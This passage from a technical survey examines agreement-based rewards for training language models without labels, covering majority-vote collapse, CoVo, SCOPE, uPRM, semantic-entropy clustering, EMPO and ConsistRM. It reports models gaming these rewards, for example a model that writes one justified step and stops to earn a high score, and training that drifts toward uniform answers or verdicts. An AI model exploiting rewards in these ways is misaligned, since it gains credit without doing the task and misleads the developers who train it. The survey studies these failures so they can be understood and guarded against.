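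Ding's predictions for individual networks were also poor. For each combination of network, settings and number of problems, he used measurements taken before training to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. They ranked the runs by risk fairly well, though. He predicted almost no growth of the shared shift in one network, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the problem is that the theory treats the coupling strength as fixed, but it can change during training.

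A model can also fail without giving the same answer to everything. When Ding added a reward for using both answers equally often, the network no longer favored one answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had learned a rule that split the inputs about evenly but had nothing to do with the sums. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, which has many more possible answers and shared directions.

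### Can errors cancel early and add up later?

Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from false majorities point in nearly unrelated directions, so they mostly cancel out in a large batch. Ding's theory holds only if the pushes from different problems add up. Both can be true if the shared part of the errors starts small and grows during training.

In Ding's model, the pushes cancel at first because different problems favor different answers, and the shared shift starts as a small chance imbalance. Measurements at that stage would show almost complete cancellation, even in a run that later collapses. Wilson and colleagues measured mostly untrained models, and their full comparison of votes with gold answers ran for 20 updates of 256 problems, or about 5,100 problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy was still rising at that point and peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems.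 The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but the evidence for cancellation comes from a period when training on votes usually still works.

The two accounts differ more on the benefit of large batches. If errors are unrelated, a larger batch makes the update more accurate. In Ding's simulations, a batch 16 times as large raised the critical number of problems only from 355 to 765. A larger batch reduces the initial imbalance but does not change how fast the imbalance grows, so it would delay a collapse without preventing it.

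Repeating Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements throughout a long DAPO run would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the vote errors on different problems should be nearly unrelated at first and become more aligned before accuracy falls. No published experiment seems to have tracked these errors through a run that long.

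## Can agreement be measured on the steps themselves?

In the collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed, the model still worked out the sucrose problem correctly before it answered 0. A vote over final answers can't use that reasoning, but a vote over steps might if most solutions reached 68.4 grams along the way. Step votes could also help in ordinary cases. If eight solutions to the restaurant bill problem give different totals but all begin with 4 × 20 = 80, their agreement supports that step even in the solutions that go wrong later.

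### Why steps are harder to match than answers

Two numerical answers match if they are the same number. Deciding whether two steps match is much harder, as four possible solutions to the restaurant bill show.

| Solution | Steps |
|---|---|
| A | Entrees 80; all food 90; tip 20% of 90 = 18; total 108 |
| B | All food 10 + 4 × 20 = 90; total 1.2 × 90 = 108 |
| C | Entrees 80; tip 20% of 80 = 16; appetizer with its own tip 12; total 108 |
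| D | Entrees 80; tip 20% of 80 = 16; total 96 |

A, B and C are all correct, but they differ in length, order and method. B's first step covers A's first two, and A's tip of 18 does not appear in B or C. Comparing steps by position gives meaningless results. The second steps end in 90, 108, 16 and 16, so 16 wins the vote. Comparing steps by content doesn't work either, because "20% of 80 = 16" is correct in C, which adds the appetizer's tip later, but wrong in D, which treats 16 as the whole tip.

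Errors also carry over into later steps. D's last line, 80 + 16 = 96, adds correctly but uses the wrong tip. Gadetsky and colleagues look only for the first faulty step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it.

One could compare only solutions that share the same opening. Continuations used to label a step meet this condition because they all start from the same partial solution, but independently written solutions soon diverge, leaving nothing to compare. A language model could instead judge whether two steps make the same claim, much as it can group free-form answers by meaning. However, 16 solutions of ten steps each contain 12,000 pairs of steps from different solutions but only 120 pairs of final answers, and each judgment about steps has to take the earlier steps into account.

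Three recent methods use a solution's intermediate steps without matching them to steps in other solutions. CoVo compares partial solutions with final answers, SCOPE weights votes by the model's confidence in its steps, and Unsupervised Process Reward Models (uPRM) use a language model to identify the first faulty step.

### CoVo: partial solutions and their final answers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, start from the idea that a correct solution should head toward its own answer early and stay on course. CoVo samples several solutions to a problem and collects their distinct final answers. It then cuts each solution off after every step and measures how readily the model would write each of those answers at that point. For a partial solution $s_i$, which contains the problem and the first $i$ steps, let $P(a \mid s_i)$ be the probability that the model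 writes the answer $a$ next. If $a$ has $n$ tokens, its distance from $s_i$ is

$$-\frac{\log P(a \mid s_i)}{n}.$$

A small distance means the model assigns the answer a high probability. The consistency of a solution is the share of its partial solutions that are closest to its own final answer. Its volatility is the position of the last partial solution that is closer to some other answer, counted from zero and divided by the number of partial solutions.

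The distances below are invented. They describe solution A when the sampled answers are 108 and 96.

| Partial solution | Distance to 108 | Distance to 96 | Nearest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the problem alone | 1.9 | 1.6 | 96 |
| 1: after "entrees 80" | 1.4 | 1.2 | 96 |
| 2: after "all food 90" | 0.5 | 1.8 | 108 |
| 3: after "tip 18" | 0.1 | 3.0 | 108 |

A has a consistency of 2/4 and a volatility of 1/4. The faulty solution D begins with the same two partial solutions, and both count in its favor because they are closest to its answer, 96. If the partial solution that ends with the 16-dollar tip is also closest to 96, D has a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0. D then looks better than A only because this model tends to leave out the appetizer.

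To turn the two quantities into a reward, CoVo groups the solutions by final answer. The simple version averages consistency minus volatility within each group. The preferred version represents each solution as an arrow, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the sum by the group size $G$, which works out to

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} c_i c_j \cos(v_i - v_j)},$$

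where $c_i$ and $v_i$ are the consistency and volatility of solution $i$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is less sensitive to outliers and otherwise behaves like the simple version. But the formula contains only differences between volatilities. Two solutions with a consistency of 0.8 earn 0.8 if both have a volatility of 0.2, and also if both have a volatility of 0.9. They earn 0.75 if one has 0.2 and the other 0.9. The preferred reward thus penalizes uneven volatility within a group, not high volatility as such.

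All solutions with the same answer receive the same reward from this formula, including any that reached 108 through two errors that cancel. CoVo uses the steps as evidence about the final answer and does not grade them. (It adds a second reward for surprising steps to keep the solutions varied, but that reward alone lowered accuracy.)

CoVo takes fairly little compute. For 16 ten-step solutions with three distinct answers, it scores 480 short answers, whereas step labels would take 1,280 continuations. However, it measures only what the model would answer immediately. After a sound step that sets up an equation, the model may be unable to guess the final number, even though most continuations from that step would reach it.

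Zhang and colleagues found large differences between correct and incorrect solutions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct solutions and 0.82 for incorrect ones. But these averages cover all problems, including many where the model prefers the correct answer from the start. They don't show whether correct solutions are more consistent when the majority answer is wrong, which is where CoVo would have to do better than a vote.

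The gains in accuracy over majority voting were small. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on unlabeled mathematics problems and tested them on other benchmarks. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Gold answers (GRPO) | Majority votes (TTRL) | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
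| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

CoVo solves only one or two more problems out of 500 than TTRL. Its larger benefit may be stability, since its rewards stayed highly accurate during training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while rewards based on majority voting were less stable. CoVo may make collapse less likely, but its formula doesn't rule it out. A collapsed model that answers 0 to every problem could earn full reward under CoVo too, because 0 would then be the nearest answer after every step.

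### SCOPE: confidence-weighted votes and subgroups

SCOPE, which *Beyond Majority Voting* introduced in December 2025, keeps the vote over final answers but gives more weight to solutions that the model wrote confidently. It measures confidence at each token from the probabilities $P(1), \dots, P(k)$ of the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

The value is high when one token has most of the probability, because the others have very low probabilities. With $k = 5$, it is 3.7 if one token has probability 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, but only 1.6 if all five have probability 0.2. SCOPE averages these values within each step and then averages the steps, so a short step counts as much as a long one. It uses the result to weight the solution's vote. The method splits steps at blank lines, so it depends on how the model formats its solutions.

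In the paper's example, a wrong answer has three votes and the correct answer has two. The correct answer wins only if its solutions have, on average, more than 1.5 times the confidence of the wrong answer's solutions. Weighting votes by confidence can therefore change a close vote but will seldom overturn a large lead.

SCOPE also divides the solutions to a problem into subgroups. For each subgroup, it draws a random sample from all the solutions, with replacement, and chooses a pseudo-outcome by weighted vote within that sample. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it matches its own subgroup's pseudo-outcome. If 18 and 12 are nearly tied, answers of 18 will earn the reward in some subgroups and answers of 12 in others, so training does not suppress the runner-up everywhere, which could plausibly slow lock-in. If one answer is far ahead, nearly all the subgroups will have the same pseudo-outcome.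 The algorithm sets the subgroup size automatically to balance the share of rewarded solutions against the variety of pseudo-outcomes.

Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, SCOPE scored 2.3 to 6.0 points higher than TTRL on AIME 2024, 0.5 to 5.0 higher on AIME 2025, and 2.3 to 5.5 higher on AMC. The paper's headline improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC are relative gains for Qwen3-8B. In absolute terms, the gain is 3.6 points on AIME 2025, or about one more problem solved, and 5.5 points on AMC.

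The paper also tested the two parts separately. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 16.48 | 9.86 | 47.13 | 27.40 |
| Step confidence only | 16.67 | 11.05 | 47.91 | 26.92 |
| Subgroups only | 20.41 | 11.77 | 47.70 | 28.36 |
| Both | 22.50 | 14.90 | 52.70 | 31.00 |

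Step confidence alone made little difference and lowered one score slightly. It helped more when combined with subgroups, though the differences are small for tests of 30 problems. Label accuracy did improve. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was 25.4% with TTRL, 29.6% with SCOPE and a single group of 64, and 30.7% with automatic subgroups. Most of that gain came without subgroups, so higher label accuracy doesn't explain why subgroups raised test scores.

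*Beyond Majority Voting* claims that step-wise confidence identifies logical errors exactly where they occur. Its formula cannot do this because it reduces all the steps to a single weight for the whole solution. In a ten-step solution, one very uncertain step accounts for a tenth of that weight. In a test that instead used a measure based on the least confident tenth of a solution, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did no better than with TTRL. None of these experiments tested whether low confidence coincides with a faulty step.

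### uPRM: finding the first faulty step without labels

Of the three methods, only uPRM tries to say which step is wrong. It scores every possible position of the first error, using the probabilities $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ that a language model gives to a plus and a minus sign after step $t$. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

If no step is faulty, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose the probability of a plus sign in solution D is 0.95 after the entrees, 0.4 after the 16-dollar tip and 0.5 after the total. Then the probability that the tip is the first error is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The probability is 0.05 for the entrees, 0.19 for the total and 0.19 for no error at all, so the method correctly picks the tip.

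During training, Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together, in random order. The scores depend mainly on the model's probabilities. Agreement matters only as a kind of consistency among the verdicts, which score well together if the model finds each one plausible after seeing the others. The method never checks whether two solutions contain the same step, and the solutions scored together need not belong to the same problem.

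Like majority voting, joint scoring can reward uniform verdicts. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could be very high when every solution got the same verdict, either an error in the first step or no error anywhere. After a dozen solutions with only plus signs, the model gives another plus a high probability. They therefore added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts are one of these two kinds. They also added a bonus for spreading probability over several possible error positions. When the bonus was too small, the scorer put almost all its probability on one verdict per solution within 400 updates. These runs reached the highest joint scores, so a high score did not show that training was going well.

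The scorer is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. The table shows its results on ProcessBench in percent. The judge in the second column is the same model without this training, and it scores each solution separately.

| Problems | Judge's F1 | uPRM's F1 | Faulty solutions with first error found | Correct solutions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44 | 89 |
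| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41 | 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35 | 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34 | 48 |

The scorer clearly improves on the judge, but it is still not very accurate on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, it fails to locate the first error in two thirds of the faulty solutions and reports an error in about half of the correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the improvement to joint scoring, but the scorer also had extra training that the judge lacked, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

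They concede that uPRM may be behind the best supervised models at locating errors. Its average F1 over the four sets is about 48. That is below the 56.5 that *FreePRM* gives for a Qwen model trained on human labels, but well above the 28.9 it gives for *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. However, uPRM's base model is larger than that Qwen model and is not specialized in mathematics.

### A shared false step and an unusual sound one

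Suppose six of eight solutions leave out the appetizer and put the whole tip at 16 dollars. A vote over steps would accept the wrong tip by six to two, just as a vote over answers would accept 96. CoVo would probably do no better, because a model that makes this mistake so often is likely to favor 96 from the start. SCOPE's weights would help only if the model wrote the wrong tip with less confidence than the right one, but it probably writes such a common mistake confidently.

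uPRM has a better chance, since a model may recognize a mistake when reading a solution even if it often makes that mistake when writing one. But its judgment of the step still comes from a language model that may share the misconception. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Looking at steps provides more detail, but no independent evidence.

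Suppose B is the only solution that goes straight from 90 to 108 by multiplying by 1.2. A vote over steps would give that line one vote in eight and reject it. Voting over final answers avoids this error if other solutions reach 108 by other routes, and CoVo would give B the same reward as those solutions.

If no other solution reaches 108, B can't win an ordinary vote, and SCOPE's weighting is very unlikely to change that. In CoVo, B's reward would equal its own consistency, so an unusual solution could outscore a popular wrong answer, but only if the model already favored 108 early on. A solution that depends on a late insight would score poorly. uPRM does not penalize a step for being rare, because it uses the probability of the plus sign after the step, not of the step itself. The model still has to follow the argument, and the false alarms on Omni-MATH suggest that it often can't. These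 outcomes are inferred from how the methods work, not from experiments on the two cases.

### Better answers without better error detection

CoVo and SCOPE report mainly final-answer accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether a method can find faulty steps. Gadetsky and colleagues' own results show how much final-answer accuracy and the ability to find faulty steps can differ. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions per problem and used various process reward models to choose one. Over MATH-500 and two other mathematics benchmarks, uPRM's choices were right 60.1% of the time on average. Nine models trained with human labels or known answers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and one of them had the same training data and setup as uPRM. Choosing a correct solution whenever one was available would have given 69.1%.

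This test hardly distinguishes good step labels from bad ones. The *Math-Shepherd* model and a Qwen model trained on PRM800K's human labels both scored 60.4%, although the two kinds of labels led to very different scores on ProcessBench. A process reward model can choose a good solution without locating the errors in the others. Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by uPRM's score for the last step alone, so its scores for the earlier steps did not directly affect the ranking.

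uPRM's largest gain over majority voting came with a much weaker solver, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The solver averaged 14.6% with one solution and 31.7% when uPRM guided a search with a budget of 256 solutions, 6.9 points better than voting. The scorer had about 14 times as many parameters as the solver, so much of this gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. Voting was harder to beat with larger solvers.

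uPRM's scores also worked as rewards for reinforcement learning on MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on the same three benchmarks after training with uPRM alone, compared with 43.2% after training with gold answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed in fewer than 50 updates when the rewards came from the version of the scorer trained on human labels, but showed no sign of collapse with uPRM.

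With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, uPRM failed too, after about 100 updates. When asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7| = 3$, the trained model correctly wrote that there were two cases to consider, then stopped. A high score for that one step was justified, but the problem remained unsolved. Adding gold-answer rewards for a tenth of the data did not always prevent this kind of exploitation.

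## How can free-form answers be counted as votes?

The votes so far have been over answers that a program can compare, such as 108 and 96 or the letters of a multiple-choice test. A program that compares text counts "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different diagnoses, although they mean the same thing. When answers are a sentence long, it may find no matches. If 16 samples are all worded differently, each gets one vote, and the tie-breaking rule picks the majority answer. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 an advantage of −0.26, even if all 16 mean the same thing.

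Explanations are also hard to count as votes, because two of them can share three claims and differ on a fourth. Proofs are harder still, because all attempts to prove a theorem end in the same statement. A vote over conclusions would be unanimous and count faulty proofs along with valid ones, while a vote over full texts would find no agreement. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting, which limits where rewards based on agreement can work.

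### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed a way to group answers by meaning, because differences in wording made the usual measures of a model's uncertainty too high. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too.

The method samples several answers to a question and sorts them into clusters one at a time. It compares each answer with one member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster, and if it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. The comparisons include the question because "Paris" is not a statement on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues made the comparisons with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to classify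 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, chose GPT-3.5 after comparing several options.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters $C_1, C_2, \dots$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

The standard version computes $P(C_i \mid x)$ by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled answers in a cluster, then rescaling the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version counts each sample as one vote for its cluster and uses the cluster's share of the votes. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

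In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the meaning.

Both papers used the entropy as a warning that an answer might be wrong, and neither used the clusters to choose an answer. But the clusters could easily be used that way, since the largest one can serve as the majority answer.

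### Ten answers and one merging decision

In this invented example, a model reads a patient's file ten times and each time names the most likely cause of the chest pain. The correct diagnosis is a heart attack.

| Answer | Samples | Cluster under two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|
| "Pulmonary embolism" | 3 | Embolism |
| "An embolism in the lung" | 1 | Embolism |
| "Heart attack" | 2 | Heart attack |
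| "Myocardial infarction" | 1 | Heart attack |
| "Heart attack caused by a blocked right coronary artery" | 2 | Heart attack, artery named |
| "Pneumonia" | 1 | Pneumonia |

The answer that names the artery entails "heart attack", but not the reverse. A strict two-way test therefore puts them in separate clusters, and embolism wins by four votes to three, two and one. If the classifier merges the two heart attack clusters, heart attack wins by five to four. The merge lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 0.94 and, more importantly, makes the majority answer correct.

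No general rule determines which decision is right, because it depends on the question. The two answers are the same if the question is what kind of emergency this is, but different if it is which artery to open. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar real case in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes gave the exact date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that clustering needs context and judgment in subtle cases.

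### Asking a model for the most consistent answer

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses into one prompt instead of clustering them, and asked the same model to select the most consistent one based on majority consensus. The model outputs only the number of the chosen response.

This can work even when no two responses match. In one of the paper's examples, every response gave a different list of names. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others, which a vote over whole answers could not have done.

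Where ordinary voting is possible, the two methods agree fairly well. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, ordinary voting got 90.4% on GSM8K and universal self-consistency got 90.2%. On MATH the figures were 37.9% and 37.4%. But with 16 samples, universal self-consistency's accuracy on GSM8K fell, and the model's choices matched the actual vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and counts imperfectly. Shuffling the order of the responses made little difference.

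They also tried TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions and have free-text answers. A separate model judged 67.7% of the selected PaLM answers truthful, compared with 62.9% for answers picked at random. Always choosing the best of the eight would have given 93.8%, so a truthful answer was nearly always available, but choosing by consistency found it only slightly more often than chance. For summaries of government reports, asking for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one brought the result closer to the human-written summary, so agreement is apparently not the best criterion for every kind of text.

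Universal self-consistency has a model judge the responses instead of counting votes, so it gives no measure of confidence. With a count, a developer can use the vote share to set aside problems with little agreement. It is also hard to tell whether the model compared the responses. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) shows the model working through the candidate answers to a grade-school problem before choosing one, but choosing among candidate programs without this step. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* adds that the extra prompt is slow and that the judging model may be biased. Its method instead trains a few special tokens that turn each response into a numerical summary, then compares the summaries.

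Universal self-consistency has a more basic limitation in training. It selects one response but provides no rule for deciding whether the other samples match it. Developers who want to use the selected response as a pseudo-outcome therefore still have to compare its meaning with that of each other sample to assign rewards.

### Rewarding an answer by the size of its cluster

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, turned the clusters into a training reward. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), gives each sample its cluster's share of the samples:

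$$r_i = \frac{|C(i)|}{G}$$

Here $C(i)$ is the cluster that contains sample $i$, and $G$ is the number of samples. TTRL would reward only the samples in the winning cluster, whereas EMPO rewards each sample in proportion to the size of its cluster. EMPO then compares the samples using GRPO's usual advantage formula. The table gives the resulting advantages for the ten diagnoses.

| Answer | Heart attack clusters separate | Heart attack clusters merged |
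|---|---|---|
| Embolism | +1.00 | −0.17 |
| Heart attack | 0.00 | +0.69 |
| Heart attack, artery named | −1.00 | +0.69 |
| Pneumonia | −2.00 | −2.74 |

With separate clusters, a winner-takes-all vote would give embolism +1.22 and every other answer −0.82. EMPO penalizes the runner-up less, which may slow lock-in, but it still pushes the model toward embolism until someone merges the two clusters.

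The average reward on a question is the sum of the squared cluster shares. It is highest, at 1, when every sample has the same meaning, so a model can maximize its reward by always giving the same answer, as it can under TTRL. Zhang and colleagues try to limit this by training only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions on which the answers are too scattered to trust. The lower threshold removes questions on which the answers already agree, though by then the model may have settled on a wrong answer.

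The free-form experiments used general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, trained on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics, economics and computer science, with 12 samples per question. The clustering model was General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. It compared only the final answers. The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

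| Model and test | Untrained | Untrained, five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | Gold answers (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| 3B, GPQA | 11.2 | 13.8 | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| 7B, GPQA | 15.9 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| 14B, GPQA | 30.6 | 33.2 | 35.3 | 35.6 |

Several of these apparently large gains start from scores below what random guessing would achieve. On GPQA, guessing would get 25%, but the untrained 7B model got 15.9%. These models must often have failed to give a usable answer. Putting worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the 3B model's MMLU-Pro score slightly more than EMPO did. For the two larger models, EMPO beat the worked examples by three to seven points on that test, which is a fairer estimate of what the training added.

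Both tests are also multiple choice, so although the models trained on free-form questions, the scores don't show whether their free-form answers improved. Zhang and colleagues removed training questions that mentioned proofs or had reference answers longer than 128 characters, so the method remains untested on the explanations and proofs that are hardest to compare.

The choice of clustering model mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues first tried a version of DeBERTa with 300 million parameters, and training suffered from frequent reward hacking. The DeBERTa model that Kuhn and colleagues used had agreed with their hand labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, but the questions in both sets have short answers. The EMPO answers included matrices and lines of code, which are harder to compare. Unlike measurement, training also amplifies a classifier's mistakes, because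 any wording that the classifier wrongly places in a large cluster earns a high reward and becomes more common.

General-Verifier solved the problem and added only about 18% to the training time of the 7B model. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does not count as supervision, because it checks only whether two answers are the same, not which is better. That seems right for the questions themselves, but somebody had to train General-Verifier to recognize equivalent answers, so the reward depends on more than the model's own samples.

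### Voting on verdicts

Another way to avoid comparing texts is to vote on a question with only two possible answers. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models that take a question and two responses, write a critique, and pick the better response. These verdicts are easy to count, however long the critiques are.

Each verdict $y_j$ is −1 if the first response is better and +1 if the second is. ConsistRM samples $K = 8$ verdicts and adds their average to the average of the labels that the same pair received earlier in training, stored in a list $E$:

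$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} e\right)$$

Suppose five verdicts favor the first response and three favor the second, so the current average is −0.25. If three of the four earlier labels favored the second response, the memory adds +0.5. The sum is then +0.25, and the second response wins. Each verdict scores +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, the pair has no label in that round and every valid verdict scores 0.

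The memory protects a label from one unlucky vote, but it also makes early mistakes slower to correct. If all the earlier labels favor the second response, even a unanimous vote for the first only brings the sum to zero, so the label cannot reverse until a later round.

Liang and colleagues add a reward for agreement between critiques, which extends the idea behind EMPO from short answers to longer text. An embedding model, Qwen3-4B-Embedding, turns each critique into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The critiques most similar to the others get a bonus of 0.1 if their verdict matches the label. Because the critiques are ranked by similarity, they don't need to be sorted into clusters. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of preference judgments.

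| Model | Untrained | Human labels | TTRL | Votes with memory | ConsistRM (with critique bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM beats training on human labels, but the comparison isn't quite even because the human-label version had no critique bonus. Without that bonus, votes with memory did about as well as human labels. The memory seems to be the important part. When Liang and colleagues removed it from the full method, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.4, slightly worse than before training.

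The labels grew more accurate during training, from 80.25% to 91.5%. But Liang and colleagues used human labels to select the data. They discarded every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, which is impossible for unlabeled pairs.

A vote on verdicts has the strengths and weaknesses of any two-option vote, and a shared bias, such as a preference for whichever response comes first, affects all the verdicts at once. ConsistRM reduced this position bias, raising the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders from 59.9% to 65.2% on average over two benchmarks. A more basic problem is that a verdict only compares two responses, so if both responses are wrong diagnoses, one of them still wins.

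### Where clustering goes wrong

If answer A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each cluster. But a classifier may match A with B and B with C without matching A with C, because small differences can add up.

Suppose a classifier treats two distances as the same if they differ by 5 kilometers but not if they differ by 10. Of eleven sampled answers, two are "about 40 kilometers", two are 45, two are 50, and five are 90. If a 45 comes first, the 40s and 50s both match it, and the cluster wins with six votes. If a 40 comes first, the 45s join it but the 50s do not, and 90 wins with five votes against four and two. The winner therefore depends on the order of the answers. The way the algorithm works makes such errors possible, but this example doesn't show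 how often they occur.

Excessive splitting has been easier to measure. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clustering methods with a human rater's groupings. When the rater found that all responses to a question meant the same thing, two-way entailment judged by a large language model separated about 20% of the pairs, a dedicated entailment classifier separated 11%, and an embedding-based method separated 21%. When the responses had several meanings, all three methods agreed with the rater on 82% to 85% of pairs. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so even 85% agreement would leave about 18 pairs wrong, though many of those errors would not affect which cluster is largest.

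If the equivalence test is strict enough, every answer ends up in its own cluster. A winner-takes-all vote then rewards an arbitrary sample. EMPO gives all the samples the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which two-way entailment fails to match two correct descriptions because they present the same facts in a different order. It argues against a yes-or-no test and proposes averaging the similarity of all pairs instead. That may measure uncertainty better, but it doesn't produce a winning answer to use as a pseudo-outcome. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the clusters and forms them from distances between embeddings.

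A loose test has the opposite fault, since it can group answers that look similar but contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. These answers differ by one letter. A similarity threshold low enough to group different phrasings of the same diagnosis might well group these two answers, though this is conjecture. If it did, the model would look certain, and both answers would earn the same reward.

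Vague answers can also pass a loose test. "A problem with the heart or lungs" is compatible with every diagnosis in the table. Strict two-way entailment keeps it out of the heart attack cluster because it does not entail a heart attack. A classifier that checks entailment in only one direction, or checks only that answers don't conflict, would let it in. If it were the first member of its cluster, heart attack and embolism could both join it. Training on cluster size would then favor vague answers, since they fit into large clusters whatever the question. The reward hacking with DeBERTa shows that a model can learn to exploit poor clustering, but Zhang and colleagues do not say that it involved vague answers.

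Partly right answers don't clearly belong to any one cluster. A response may name the right disease and the wrong cause, and so agree with one cluster on the first point and another on the second. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that equal meaning is harder to apply to passages with many claims. They tested a workaround on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They broke each biography into factual claims, 150 in all, and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether a claim was true.

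The procedure replaces one impossible vote with many manageable ones, much as step labels divide up a solution. The difference is that one can ask about a person's birthplace and profession separately, while the steps of an argument depend on what came before. So a question about step six would have to include the first five steps, along with any mistakes in them.

### Unstable answers and repeated errors

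Even perfect clustering only shows whether the model's answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

Many wrong answers are unstable. Across 30 combinations of question sets and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored a randomly drawn wrong answer higher than a randomly drawn correct one 79% of the time. Entropy without clustering did so 69% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that confabulations are a main source of mistakes, because a method that can detect only unstable answers would otherwise have done worse.

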